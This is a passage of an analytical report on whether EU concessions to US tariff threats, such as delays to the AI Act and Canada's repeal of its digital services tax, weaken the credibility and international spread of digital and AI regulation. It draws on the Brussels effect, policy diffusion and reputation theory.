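# How backing down under foreign pressure affects the credibility and spread of AI rules

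## What backing down means, and how one country's rules spread

Most governments that regulate digital platforms and artificial intelligence regulate companies based elsewhere, above all in the United States. The US government therefore has a stake in other countries' laws, and since 2025 it has put pressure on those countries by imposing tariffs, breaking off trade talks and banning visas. A government under such pressure can keep its rule and accept the consequences, or it can back down. Backing down means repealing, softening, delaying, no longer enforcing or never proposing a rule because another government threatened penalties. The European Union is the main case because it has written many such rules and other countries have often copied them.

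Canada backed down on its digital services tax over one weekend. The tax applied to large companies' revenue from online services. It took 3% of what a company earned from Canadian users above $20 million a year, backdated to 2022, and the first payment was due on Monday, 30 June 2025. On the Friday before, Zawya reported, President Donald Trump broke off trade talks with Canada, called the tax a "blatant attack" and promised a new tariff on Canadian goods within a week. Canada gave way late on Sunday, "just hours before" the deadline, according to Reuters' *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with US* (2025). The official notice, Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025), announced that the government would halt collection, introduce a bill to repeal the tax, and resume negotiations with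 a view to a deal by 21 July. Canada gained only the resumption of talks that day.

Critics of such retreats argue that yielding to a threat weakens a regulator's leverage, meaning its ability to get others to accept its terms in later disputes, because it shows that threats work and so invites more of them. They also argue that fewer companies and governments will follow the regulator's rules after a retreat, since they follow a foreign standard partly because they expect it to last and be enforced. Either claim could be true without the other, and both could be wrong. The government that made the threat may be satisfied and stop, and a softened rule may be easier to copy than the strict one.

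### Five ways to back down

Repeal is the most visible form of backing down and the hardest to undo. A legislature has to vote for it, and a later government that wants the rule back has to pass it again, probably under the same threat. Softening removes part of a law and leaves the rest in force, and few people notice besides lawyers and the affected companies. In November 2025, for example, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to drop a registration requirement for certain AI systems and let companies declare for themselves that a system is low-risk, as Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova describe for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The proposal alone does not show that foreign pressure caused the change. Reversing such a change takes a full legislative procedure, and hardly anyone campaigns to restore a registration requirement.

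A delay is easy to see because it sets a new date, and on paper it ends when that date arrives, but regulators may postpone the rules again. The EU has moved the main duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later, so a company deciding now whether to build for December 2027 has to guess whether the EU will delay them again.

Non-enforcement, where an authority opens no case or stops pursuing one, is much harder to detect. To an outsider, a year without fines could mean that officials fear tariffs, that companies are complying, or that the office is short of staff. Non-enforcement is also the easiest form of backing down to reverse, because the law is intact and a new commissioner can open a case right away.

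A decision never to propose a rule leaves almost no trace. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that were planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. A finance minister who shelves a draft tax in response holds no vote and makes no announcement, so there is formally nothing to reverse. The minister could revive the draft at any time, but the tariff threat would still stand.

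Any count of concessions will therefore lean towards repeals and delays and miss many of the others. Visibility also matters differently for credibility and for spread. A government that made a threat knows what it demanded and can usually tell whether it got it. A third country considering copying the rule, or a company considering following it worldwide, knows only what is public. So a quiet concession could weaken a regulator's leverage with Washington but have little effect on the spread of its rules. A highly public retreat for purely domestic reasons could discourage imitators, but Washington would learn nothing from it about whether threats work.

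### The tools of pressure, and the US case for using them

Tariffs are the main tool. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law the administration had relied on does not authorise presidents to impose them. EY (2026) reported that the administration then turned to other statutes, including Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the US investigate foreign practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs or other restrictions.

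The Section 301 procedure is public and fairly slow. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) can open an investigation on its own initiative, after advice from a committee of government agencies. Under Section 301(b), it asks whether a foreign practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens or restricts US commerce, even if the practice breaches no trade agreement. USTR must seek consultations with the other government, take written comments and hold a hearing. In a 2026 investigation of Germany, the comment period ran to 10 August and the hearing date was 22 September. Investigations into manufacturing overcapacity opened in March 2026, and in November USTR (2026) found against 14 economies and proposed measures. The other government can change its rule during the investigation, which in that case took about eight months. In July 2026 Trump announced a Section 301 investigation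 of EU fines on American technology companies, writing, as DW reported, that the US is not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe.

Tariffs of this kind need not fall on the industry in dispute. Yan Guangpu, an anti-dumping specialist, told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Section 301 actions typically extend the dispute to another sector, so exporters with no connection to technology may bear the cost of regulating a search engine (Feng Difan, 2026). In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne to get France to drop its digital services tax. Such a threat gives wine growers a reason to lobby against a tax they would never pay, so some of the pressure on the government becomes domestic.

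A government can also use tariffs it has already imposed as leverage. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that relief from the duties on steel and aluminium would depend on the EU scaling back its platform laws. A government can threaten services as well as goods. According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, USTR named European service companies, including the logistics group DHL, the software maker SAP and the AI developer Mistral, and noted that US law permits fees or restrictions on foreign services. Suspending talks, as in Canada's case, does little harm to the side making the threat and takes effect at once.

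Visa bans target individuals. *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules* (Bahgat, 2025) reported that the US State Department would deny visas to Thierry Breton, formerly the Commission's top technology regulator, and to four anti-disinformation campaigners, whom it accused of censorship. Breton had already left office, so the ban on him could affect regulation only by influencing his successors. The ABA Journal reported that the Commission defended its "sovereign right to regulate" and promised a swift response if necessary. It could respond under the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that allows countermeasures, including against services, when another country uses trade threats to change EU policy.

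The US government regards all this as self-defence. The White House memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (February 2025) argues that foreign governments try to take revenue from the American digital economy through taxes and fines instead of building up their own economies. It says the American digital economy alone is bigger than the entire economy of Australia, Canada or most EU members. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in July 2026 that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2% of the EU's budget, a bigger contribution than many member states make.

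The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, examines the EU's platform competition law in more detail in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). ITIF notes that two long rounds of transatlantic talks on trade and technology failed, and explores the grounds for and scope of a Section 301 investigation of that law if the current dialogue also fails. It complains that the EU is intransigent, which is nearly the opposite of what European critics of the Commission say. If the American objections are sound, a regulator that backs down is also correcting a bad rule, and that improvement has to be weighed against any loss of credibility.

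### The EU laws at issue

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, sets the conditions under which organisations may process personal data. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules of conduct for very large platforms ("gatekeepers"), such as a ban on ranking their own services above rivals' in search results. These rules apply in advance, whereas ordinary competition law requires an investigation after the fact. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content, advertising and transparency on online platforms, with the heaviest duties for those with more than 45 million users in the EU.

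The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses and sets requirements for high-risk systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit or border control, or built into regulated products. Chatbots and deepfakes require only disclosure. General-purpose models, such as large language models, are subject to separate requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. The AI part, which delayed the high-risk requirements, became law in summer 2026.

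### The Brussels effect and its five conditions

Before becoming a legal scholar, Maria Patrin worked as a consultant in Brussels and regularly travelled to Japan to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation. In her book review *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect* (Patrin, 2021), she recalls not suspecting at the time that she was part of a wider phenomenon. Japanese companies wanted to know about EU law because they meant to follow it, though no treaty obliged Japan to do so.

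Anu Bradford of Columbia University named this phenomenon in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). She argued that the EU exports its standards by regulating its own market, without using international institutions or seeking other nations' cooperation. The standards spread through the incentives of companies that want to sell in that market. The effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules to their business elsewhere, and *de jure* when other governments write similar rules into their own law. It requires five conditions, and a concession does not affect them all equally.

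| Condition | Meaning | Can a concession change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | The market is too valuable for companies to leave | No |
| Regulatory capacity | The regulator has the expertise and the powers to write and enforce rules | Yes |
| Strict standards | The rules demand more than those elsewhere | Yes, directly |
| Inelastic targets | Whatever the rules apply to cannot move away, as capital can and consumers cannot | No |
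| Non-divisibility | One version for the whole world costs a company less than several | Only indirectly |

Market size and inelasticity survive any retreat, because consumers do not leave Europe when the Commission postpones a law. *The Brussels Effect and the GDPR* argues that strictness and capacity, by contrast, depend on what EU institutions do, which a foreign government can try to change. Repealing or softening a law lowers strictness, and delaying it reduces strictness to nothing for as long as the delay lasts. Non-enforcement leaves the strict text in place but erodes capacity, or at least other people's estimate of it.

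Delaying a rule can weaken non-divisibility. A company that designs a product while a strict rule is in force has to build a compliant version anyway, and may then find it cheapest to sell that version everywhere. If the rule is postponed, the company builds the non-compliant version first. By the time the rule applies, that version already has paying customers outside Europe, so keeping it for them and making a separate one for the EU costs less than it would have without the delay. This is an inference from Bradford's logic that nobody has measured for AI, but it suggests that even a delay that ends on schedule could reduce the spread of a rule.

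The effect can also fade without foreign pressure. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* argues that the EU's underlying advantages, including the lack of alternative global standards, are largely intact. It argues that if the EU's influence over technology declines, the cause will be law-makers who trusted in that influence and neglected good regulatory practice. On this view, a concession that fixes a clumsy law might help it spread to other countries.

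### Four routes from one country's law to another's

Bradford's conditions explain the behavior of companies better than that of governments. Older research on governments studies what political scientists call diffusion, in which one country's choice of policy affects another's. Diffusion differs from convergence, in which several countries arrive at the same policy independently because they face the same problem. *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of this research, defines diffusion as a consequence of interdependence and sorts its mechanisms into coercion, competition, learning and emulation. The labels come from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett's *Introduction* to a 2006 symposium on how liberal economic and political policies spread around the world. The four mechanisms lead to different expectations about what happens after the originator of a rule retreats.

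Under coercion, a country adopts a policy because a stronger country penalizes refusal or rewards compliance. The US threats are a clear example, but critics say the EU does the same. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) objects that the EU uses conditions on market access to impose its rules on people who had no vote on them. If EU rules spread this way, imitators should gradually abandon them once the EU stops insisting. If imitators are instead responding to American threats, those most exposed to the United States should be the most likely to drop their laws, whatever the EU does.

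Rules spread through competition when governments match the policies of countries they compete with for trade and investment. An EU retreat should then affect Europe's close economic rivals most, because they would be at a disadvantage if they kept a rule that Europe had relaxed. Countries that compete little with Europe should hardly react.

Learning means that governments copy what seems to have worked, so what they learn from a retreat depends on the reason for it. A regulator that drops a rule because it proved costly and useless gives other governments evidence against the rule. If it drops the same rule under threat of tariffs, they learn that the rule is expensive to defend, and a large country might conclude that it can afford to adopt the rule anyway.

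In emulation, a government copies a model to gain standing or legitimacy, because respected countries have it. If rules spread this way, a retreat should reduce the rule's appeal broadly, including in countries that trade little with the EU and that Washington has not threatened. The retreat should mostly affect new laws, since a country seldom repeals a statute merely because the model has lost standing.

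In a later book, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons found strong support for competition and emulation. They found much less for learning in the textbook sense, because working out which foreign policies succeeded, and why, takes more information and inference than governments can manage. They studied policies such as taxation, privatisation and the opening of capital markets. It is uncertain how far their ranking applies to AI rules, whose effect on investment is harder to trace than that of a tax rate. If it does apply, imitators will pay more attention to the fact that the EU retreated, and less to its reasons, than the learning account supposes.

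### An early forecast for AI

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the AI Act would spread, three years before the Commission proposed to delay it. They worked from the Commission's 2021 draft and restated Bradford's conditions for AI: favourable market properties, stringency, regulatory capacity, inelastic demand, and a high cost of differentiation (running separate versions for the EU and for everyone else). Differentiation is expensive for some AI systems because of what they call "early forking". If compliance requires changing a basic feature early in development, a company that wants two versions has to maintain two technology stacks from then on.

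They tentatively concluded that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the law. They expected the *de facto* effect to be strongest for high-risk systems, an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market, and especially for medical devices, some worker-management systems, certain legal technology and some biometric categorisation. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. The added cost looked bearable. The Commission estimated it at 6–10% of investment in a high-risk system, though a study it had commissioned gave a figure as high as 17%. They expected a weaker *de facto* effect for the DMA and DSA, since a platform can behave differently in different countries at little cost and may profit from doing so.

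They saw several ways other governments might follow the EU. Governments could use its law as a blueprint, agree on it in international bodies, match it to spare companies that already complied a second set of requirements, or respond to EU trade conditions. China seemed more likely than the United States to copy the EU because it had borrowed from EU law before.

Two parts of the forecast matter more now than they did in 2022. Siegmann and Anderljung said the EU's rules could have an effect abroad only if they were stricter than other countries' on at least one dimension. They also thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the US to write stricter law than the EU. What Allison and Rugova call the "Washington Pull" works towards permissiveness instead, and needs no American statute to spread. The main prediction concerned the high-risk duties, which the EU has since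 postponed, so it cannot be properly tested until those duties apply.

### Telling pressure apart from other causes

If a government delays a law after being threatened over it, the timing suggests that the threat caused the delay but does not prove it. In the case of the AI Act, the EU had a good reason for a delay in any political climate. Companies were to demonstrate compliance through technical standards, but as of June 2026 the EU had published no reference to any of those standards in its Official Journal. Over the same period, American officials were demanding looser digital rules, and European politicians had their own worries about competitiveness. Perugini, in *Europe's regulatory double bind*, argues that outside pressure shapes what the EU does with its laws, but concedes that the weight of that pressure in this case "cannot be determined from public sources alone".

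Comparing the rules a government changed with the rules the foreign power complained about can help show whether it backed down. US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg blamed the DMA for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation with the EU on AI, and Lutnick's demands concerned the DMA and DSA. Yet the Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act and the GDPR and left both of those laws unchanged. The day before presenting it, the Commission opened three DMA investigations into cloud services. This mismatch is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the EU did what the US asked. The Commission could still have offered changes to one law to protect another, but if so, Lutnick's reply that the changes did not go far enough suggests that the plan failed.

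Dates and beneficiaries also help show whether foreign pressure caused a change. If officials had drafted a plan to delay before the threat, the threat did not prompt the plan, though it may have affected the final length of the delay. A change that mainly relieves small European companies looks domestic in origin, unlike one written around a few American platforms. Minutes and leaked drafts would be better evidence than either, where they exist. Canada's tax is one of the easier cases, because the government had let the tax stand until the last weekend, the threat came on the Friday, and the ministry itself gave the trade talks as its reason for backing down.

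A further difficulty with the second claim, about the spread of rules, is that the United States presses both the EU and countries that have copied it. If the EU weakens a platform rule and an Asian government then shelves its own version, that government may have lost confidence in the EU's model, or it may have received the same threat. The two may also have concluded separately that the rule was a poor one.

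Separating the effect of American pressure from that of lost European credibility requires comparing companies and countries that differ in their exposure to that pressure. Washington does not threaten American firms with tariffs for following EU rules abroad, so if they stop following them after the EU retreats, the retreat is the more likely reason. Among governments, the most useful case would be a country that has drafted a law on the EU's model, sells little to the United States and has not been threatened by it. If such countries pass their bills while threatened ones drop theirs, American pressure explains the pattern better than a loss of European credibility.

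## Does yielding once invite further demands? Theory and past evidence

Canada gave up its digital services tax under pressure from Washington. If the retreat encouraged Washington to make another demand, Canada stood to lose more than the tax, and nobody could have known that weekend how much more. Machiavelli argued both for and against yielding. He warned that a ruler who yields to a threat to avoid a war usually gets the war anyway, because the other side "will seek to extort further concessions". But in the next paragraph, as Treisman (2004) observes in *Rational Appeasement*, he advised a ruler with several enemies to give some possessions to one of them.

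Modern researchers disagree in much the same way. They mainly study reputation for resolve, meaning what others infer from a government's past conduct about whether it will stand firm next time.

### The chain-store paradox

The theory began with Selten's *The chain store paradox* (1978), which describes a chain with a branch in each of several towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. Every rival knows what happened in the earlier towns.

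Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) gives the story simple payoffs. A rival that stays out gets 0. A rival that enters gets *b* (between 0 and 1) if the chain shares the market and *b* − 1 (a loss) if the chain fights. The chain gets more than 1 if the rival stays out, 0 if the chain shares the market and −1 if the chain fights.

Selten showed that the chain would never fight if everyone knew the payoffs and reasoned correctly, even though fighting the first few rivals might seem a good way to scare off the rest. In the last town the chain has nobody left to scare, so it shares the market, and the last rival, knowing this, enters. In the town before that, a price war would achieve nothing, because the last rival will enter whatever happens. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation,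 Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a long record of price wars would not help the chain, because a rival who is certain of its payoffs has no reason to treat its past behaviour as a guide.

The same reasoning applies if a regulator takes the place of the chain and a foreign government's successive demands take the place of the rivals. Fighting means enforcing the rule and suffering the tariffs. If everybody knows that the tariffs would hurt the regulator more than the rule is worth to it, the regulator yields every time. Its first concession does not invite the later demands, which would have come anyway. A concession can damage a reputation only if others learn something new from it.

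### How a little doubt restores deterrence

Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption in the story, letting the rivals believe there is a small chance that the chain is "strong", meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing a market. A "weak" chain, which would rather share, now has a reason to fight early on, because rivals may take it for a strong one. If it ever shares a market, rivals learn that it is weak, since a strong chain would have fought.

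The doubt can be very small. In their solution, a rival with *n* towns still to play, its own included, stays out if it puts the chance of a strong chain above *b*ⁿ. If *b* is 1/2, the threshold is 1/2 for the last rival, 1/4 for the one before, then 1/8 and 1/16. If the rivals see a 10% chance that the chain is strong, which is between 1/16 and 1/8, nobody enters until three towns remain. In a chain of 20 towns, 17 rivals stay out. When a rival enters the third-last town, a weak chain fights it one time in three.

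Milgrom and Roberts define a reputation as what others believe about a player's hidden characteristics. In their model, a reputation is worth more, and justifies bigger losses to protect it, the more often its owner will need it. A regulator that expects American pressure to end with the presidential term in January 2029 therefore has less reason to put up with tariffs now than one that expects decades of pressure.

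Kreps and Wilson also looked at a single rival with repeated chances to enter, where neither side is sure of the other's payoffs. This case is closer to a dispute between the United States and the EU, because Washington has a reputation to protect too. Each side may then keep fighting at a loss, hoping the other will give up first. So even in the models that best support standing firm, a side that does so accepts losses now for a later gain it may not get.

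### A worked example

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a firm regulator resists a threat 90% of the time and a soft one 30%. A foreign government cannot tell which type it faces but thinks the probability that the regulator is firm is 0.6, so it puts the chance of resistance at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The government gains 3 if a threat succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. If *r* is the chance of resistance, the average gain from a threat is 3(1 − *r*) − *r*, which is positive when *r* is below 0.75. The government makes the threat because 0.66 is below that threshold.

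Suppose the regulator yields. A firm regulator yields with probability 0.1 and a soft one with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, the probability that this regulator is firm falls from 0.6 to (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.7), or about 0.18. The chance that it will resist the next threat falls to about 0.41. If it had resisted, that chance would have risen to about 0.79, and another threat would not have been worth making.

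Suppose instead that the regulator delays a rule when it has good domestic reasons to, such as companies still waiting for technical standards. A firm regulator would then delay with probability 0.6 and a soft one with probability 0.8, so the delay lowers the belief that the regulator is firm only from 0.60 to 0.53.

| What the regulator did | Belief that it is firm | Chance that it resists the next threat | Average value of a threat to the other side |
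|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Yielded to a threat | 0.18 | 0.41 | 1.38 |
| Resisted a threat | 0.82 | 0.79 | −0.16 |
| Delayed with a plausible domestic reason | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

How much observers change their view of a regulator depends on how much more likely a soft regulator is than a firm one to do what they saw. A soft regulator is seven times as likely to yield to the threat, but only a third more likely to delay a rule that was not ready. A concession with a plausible domestic cause is therefore weak evidence that a regulator is soft, if observers know of the cause and believe it. They may not believe it, because any government under pressure would like to have a domestic excuse.

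Domestic decisions can also affect a country's reputation abroad. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that a leader's choices at home may matter as much as past foreign policy. They cite an aide to the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who reported that a domestic decision by President Reagan had impressed Soviet officials. If a regulator postpones a law for purely domestic reasons, foreign governments may still see it as willing to postpone others.

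The government's loss from a failed threat also matters. The government makes a threat when the chance of resistance is below its gain divided by the sum of its gain and its loss. If the loss were 3 instead of 1, perhaps because the target could retaliate against American services, the cutoff would be 0.5. The regulator would then be safe at 0.66 but exposed at 0.41, so one concession would be enough to invite a threat. If the loss were only 0.1, the cutoff would be 0.97, and the government would threaten even a regulator it knew to be firm. A government loses very little by posting a threat on social media, so a country that receives many such threats has not necessarily acquired a reputation for weakness.

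### Yielding to save strength

Treisman objects that the chain-store models leave out limited resources. He models a central power that faces two challengers in turn. If fighting the first uses up much of its strength, the second may attack because the central power is weaker, even if fighting proved its resolve. Conceding to the first challenger can then be the only way to deter the second. When fighting would use up enough of its resources, even a highly resolved central power would concede, so observers learn nothing about its resolve from the concession.

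His historical examples are the British Empire, whose selective concessions apparently slowed its break-up, and Spain under Philip IV, which fought for its reputation regardless of cost and declined faster. A regulator also has limited resources, such as the patience of its exporters and the unity of the governments behind it. The EU could rationally concede on a law it values little to keep its members united in defending one it values more. The argument fails if the other side doubts that the EU will ever use the resources it has saved.

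### Do governments keep score?

All of this assumes that governments draw conclusions from each other's past behaviour. Two influential books cast doubt on that. Jonathan Mercer (1996) argued from psychological research that leaders attribute an adversary's firmness to its character but attribute its backing down to the situation, and so do not expect it to back down again. On his account, a government can earn a reputation among its adversaries for firmness but not for weakness. Daryl Press (2005) studied European politics in the 1930s and US–Soviet relations in the Cold War. He found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policy-makers predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. They looked at its power and its interests in the dispute at hand.

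If Mercer and Press are right, American officials judge whether the EU will give way on a law by how much the EU exports to the United States and how much it cares about the law, not by how it behaved in the last dispute.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) reply in *Revisiting Reputation* that leaders estimate an opponent's interests partly from its past behaviour. Once leaders conclude that an opponent cares little about an issue, they need not mention the episode that convinced them. They also draw such conclusions before a crisis and concentrate on new information during it. Argentina's foreign minister had inferred from Suez in 1956 and from Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate over colonial questions rather than fight. This helped persuade the Argentine government to invade the Falkland Islands in 1982. A historian who studied only the weeks after the invasion would find no direct evidence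 that Britain's reputation had mattered.

They then tested the question statistically, using 2,332 militarised incidents from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They gave a country a bad mark if it had yielded in an earlier dispute without using force, and the mark faded over ten years. They controlled for power, alliances, democracy, distance and how often the country had been in disputes.

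A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. For challenges from countries other than the one it had yielded to, the increase was about 60%, so bystanders drew conclusions too, though weaker ones. The effect was by far the largest for territory, where a country that had backed down was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. If it had yielded over something else, any effect on territorial challenges was far smaller and not statistically significant. Firmness also helped. A country without a military victory in ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

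Most pairs of countries have no dispute in most years, so a doubled risk can still be small. A country may also have yielded because it had become weaker in ways the controls miss, and that weakness could explain the later challenges too. The result held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for all lasting differences between pairs of countries, but a recent decline could still explain it.

In an article for War on the Rocks, they pointed to similar findings elsewhere, including evidence that governments that concede to separatist rebels face more challenges than those that hold firm. A critic replied there that a state's record probably does influence its potential adversaries, but that the United States need not intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. By then the two sides held similar views. Few scholars still defend the Cold War idea that weakness anywhere invites trouble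 everywhere. The statistics support only a narrower claim, that yielding raises the risk of further challenges, mainly from the same opponent and over the same kind of issue.

### Allies concede more than adversaries

Tariffs have more in common with economic sanctions than with naval deployments. Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, counts manipulating tariff rates as economic coercion, along with boycotts, aid suspensions and asset freezes. He starts with two cases. UN sanctions from 1990 cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, yet Iraq refused to give up any Kuwaiti territory. In 1991 the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel over new housing in the occupied territories. This did far less damage, but the following year a new Israeli government agreed to freeze new settlements.

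Drezner (1998), in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, explains the difference by how much future conflict the target expects. A government that expects many more conflicts with the country threatening it worries that any concession will weaken it in the next one. An ally expects few such conflicts and mainly compares the immediate costs of conceding and refusing. Governments are therefore more eager to coerce adversaries but win larger concessions from allies, which is the paradox in the title. Drezner predicts the largest concessions from an ally that would lose much more than the country threatening it. Canada fits that description because it depends far more on trade with the United States than the United States does on trade with Canada. Drezner's statistical tests strongly supported the model.

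This shows that governments act as if concessions will hurt them later, but it doesn't show that they are right. It also suggests that repeated demands, like those that followed the 2025 trade deal between the US and the EU, may lead an ally to expect conflict, which should make it concede less.

Drezner's later study, *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), analysed sanctions with economic or regulatory aims, which are closer to the threats over digital rules. A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has every reason to concede before they start, so successful coercion should mostly end with a threat. The data strongly supported this. A count of only the tariffs that the United States imposed over digital laws would therefore include many of its failures and leave out its successes. *Using the Carrot as the Stick* cites further research in which threats of severe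 costs worked far better than threats of milder ones.

That finding is consistent with Mercer's and Press's arguments, since governments that give in to expensive threats are responding to power and interests. It also leaves open whether those governments then received more demands than they would have if they had refused.

### When the threatener cannot promise to stop

A threat gives the target a reason to comply only if compliance makes the punishment less likely. It therefore needs an assurance, a promise to stop pressing if the target meets the demand. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country would lose 10 from a tariff and 4 from giving up a rule. If refusal means a certain tariff and compliance means none, the country complies. If it expects to face the tariff anyway with probability *q*, it loses 4 + 10*q* on average by complying. Once *q* exceeds 0.6, it does better to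 refuse. A government that keeps pressing after each concession raises *q* for everyone watching, and so weakens its later threats.

In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calculates that strong states get their way in only about a third of their attempts at coercion. He blames an "assurance dilemma", in which steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe the promise to stop if the target gives in. This success rate is compatible with Drezner's finding that threats often work, because Pauly's cases are efforts to stop nuclear programmes in countries such as Iraq and Iran, where the target may fear for its survival. A government that drops a tax on online advertising risks much less.

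*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser, 2010) suggests that threats against much weaker states often fail because the targets may resist to build a reputation that will deter further demands. A challenger that recognised this could get the target to accept by asking for less or offering something in return, but military strength creates information problems that make this harder. Washington can also offer something in return, such as lower tariffs on cars or steel in exchange for a change to a digital law.

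*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) gives a simpler explanation for resistance. The target may have no hope of deterring anyone, but if it expects further demands whatever it does, it might as well keep what it has. In the paper's experiment, 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis set in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands administered by Japan. Some read that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

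The record of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. It raised their confidence in China's assurances by about a third of a point on a five-point scale and had no detectable effect on how seriously they took its threats. Greater Chinese military power made the threats more credible and the assurances less so, but the effect on threats was about twice as large, so on balance power made respondents more willing to give in. The respondents were members of the public imagining a military crisis, and trade officials might weigh the same information differently. Still, the experiment isolates the effect of restraint, which historical data cannot do.

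Assurances may matter less in milder disputes. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus find that threats are widely useful in negotiations, but assurances are necessary only when war would break out without them. A regulator may also accept some risk of further demands if each one is small. However, the US has increasingly embraced unpredictability in its foreign policy, as the American Academy in Berlin (2026) noted when announcing a talk on coercive diplomacy. Unpredictability may make a target more afraid to refuse, but it also gives the target less reason to believe that complying will help.

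### How far this applies to regulation

Disputes over digital rules have some of the features that strengthened reputations in the military data. The same governments repeatedly dispute similar laws, and new leaders inherit their predecessors' record. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a past retreat had much the same effect whether or not the leader responsible was still in office. Cebul and colleagues expect assurances to matter most when future demands are likely to resemble the present one, because a concession then reveals more about how the target will respond to those demands.

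Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that retreating on a territorial issue invited further challenges on the same issue, but they report in a footnote that this pattern did not hold for disputes over policy. They suggest that the policy category may be too mixed to show it. Still, a dispute over a platform law is a dispute over policy, so the fifteenfold effect for territory is a very poor guide to it. The doubled risk can't be applied as an exact figure either, since a tariff threat is much easier to make than a military one.

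Regulators also have less freedom to yield than generals do. The European Commission cannot repeal the DMA on its own, because repeal requires the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. The EU's courts can also review both the Commission's actions and its failures to act. If such constraints made even a soft regulator in the worked example stand firm 80% of the time, the chance of resistance would start at 0.86 and fall only to 0.84 after one concession. That is still well above 0.75, the level below which threats become worthwhile, so the legal constraints would protect the regulator almost regardless of its reputation.

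They protect it less where officials have discretion. The Commission decides when to open a case, how long to investigate and how large a fine to impose. A foreign government that understands this will press on those decisions, where a concession is also hard to detect.

Divided powers also make it hard for the regulator to give credible promises. The Commission can promise to soften a law and then fail to win the votes. The foreign government therefore has a reason to keep up the pressure until the legislature acts, and in doing so it may only be repeating its original demand. Testing whether a concession invited more demands requires separating new demands from old ones that the regulator has not yet met.

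### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | After a country yields | After a country resists |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation for resolve | New demands come sooner or are larger, mostly over similar rules, and other governments begin to make them | New demands become rarer or smaller |
| Power and interests | Demands depend on the country's exposure to US trade and on what American companies have at stake; its record adds nothing | The same |
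| Plausible domestic cause | Demands hardly change, if observers know the reason and believe it | Keeping a rule despite good reasons to delay it makes the country look firmer |
| Limited resources | The country defends the rules it values most more effectively | It has less support left for the next dispute and may give way there |
| Weak assurances | Demands continue, and governments that have watched this concede less | Demands continue |

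Further demands after a concession are consistent with several of these explanations, so telling them apart requires a comparison with countries that were equally exposed to the United States but refused. If the countries that refused received fewer new demands, reputation is the most likely reason. If they received just as many, yielding did not cause the demands, and the next question is whether US threats still work as well as they did. If governments repeatedly concede less than before to equally severe threats, that would suggest they no longer believe compliance will prevent further demands.

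## The 2025 trade deal between the US and the EU, and the demands that followed

In July 2025 the EU accepted a trade deal that its critics called a capitulation. Over the next six months, American officials put new pressure on the EU or its citizens at least five times, four of them over digital rules. This is weaker evidence than it seems that concessions invite further demands, because the EU had promised almost nothing about its digital rules, and Washington had wanted most of what it later demanded since before the deal.

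### What each side promised

Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, struck the deal in Scotland on 27 July 2025. Trump had threatened a 30% tariff on EU goods from 1 August. The EU had prepared countermeasures against up to €93 billion of American exports from 7 August, as the law firm Covington (2025) noted. The two sides published the terms a month later in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025).

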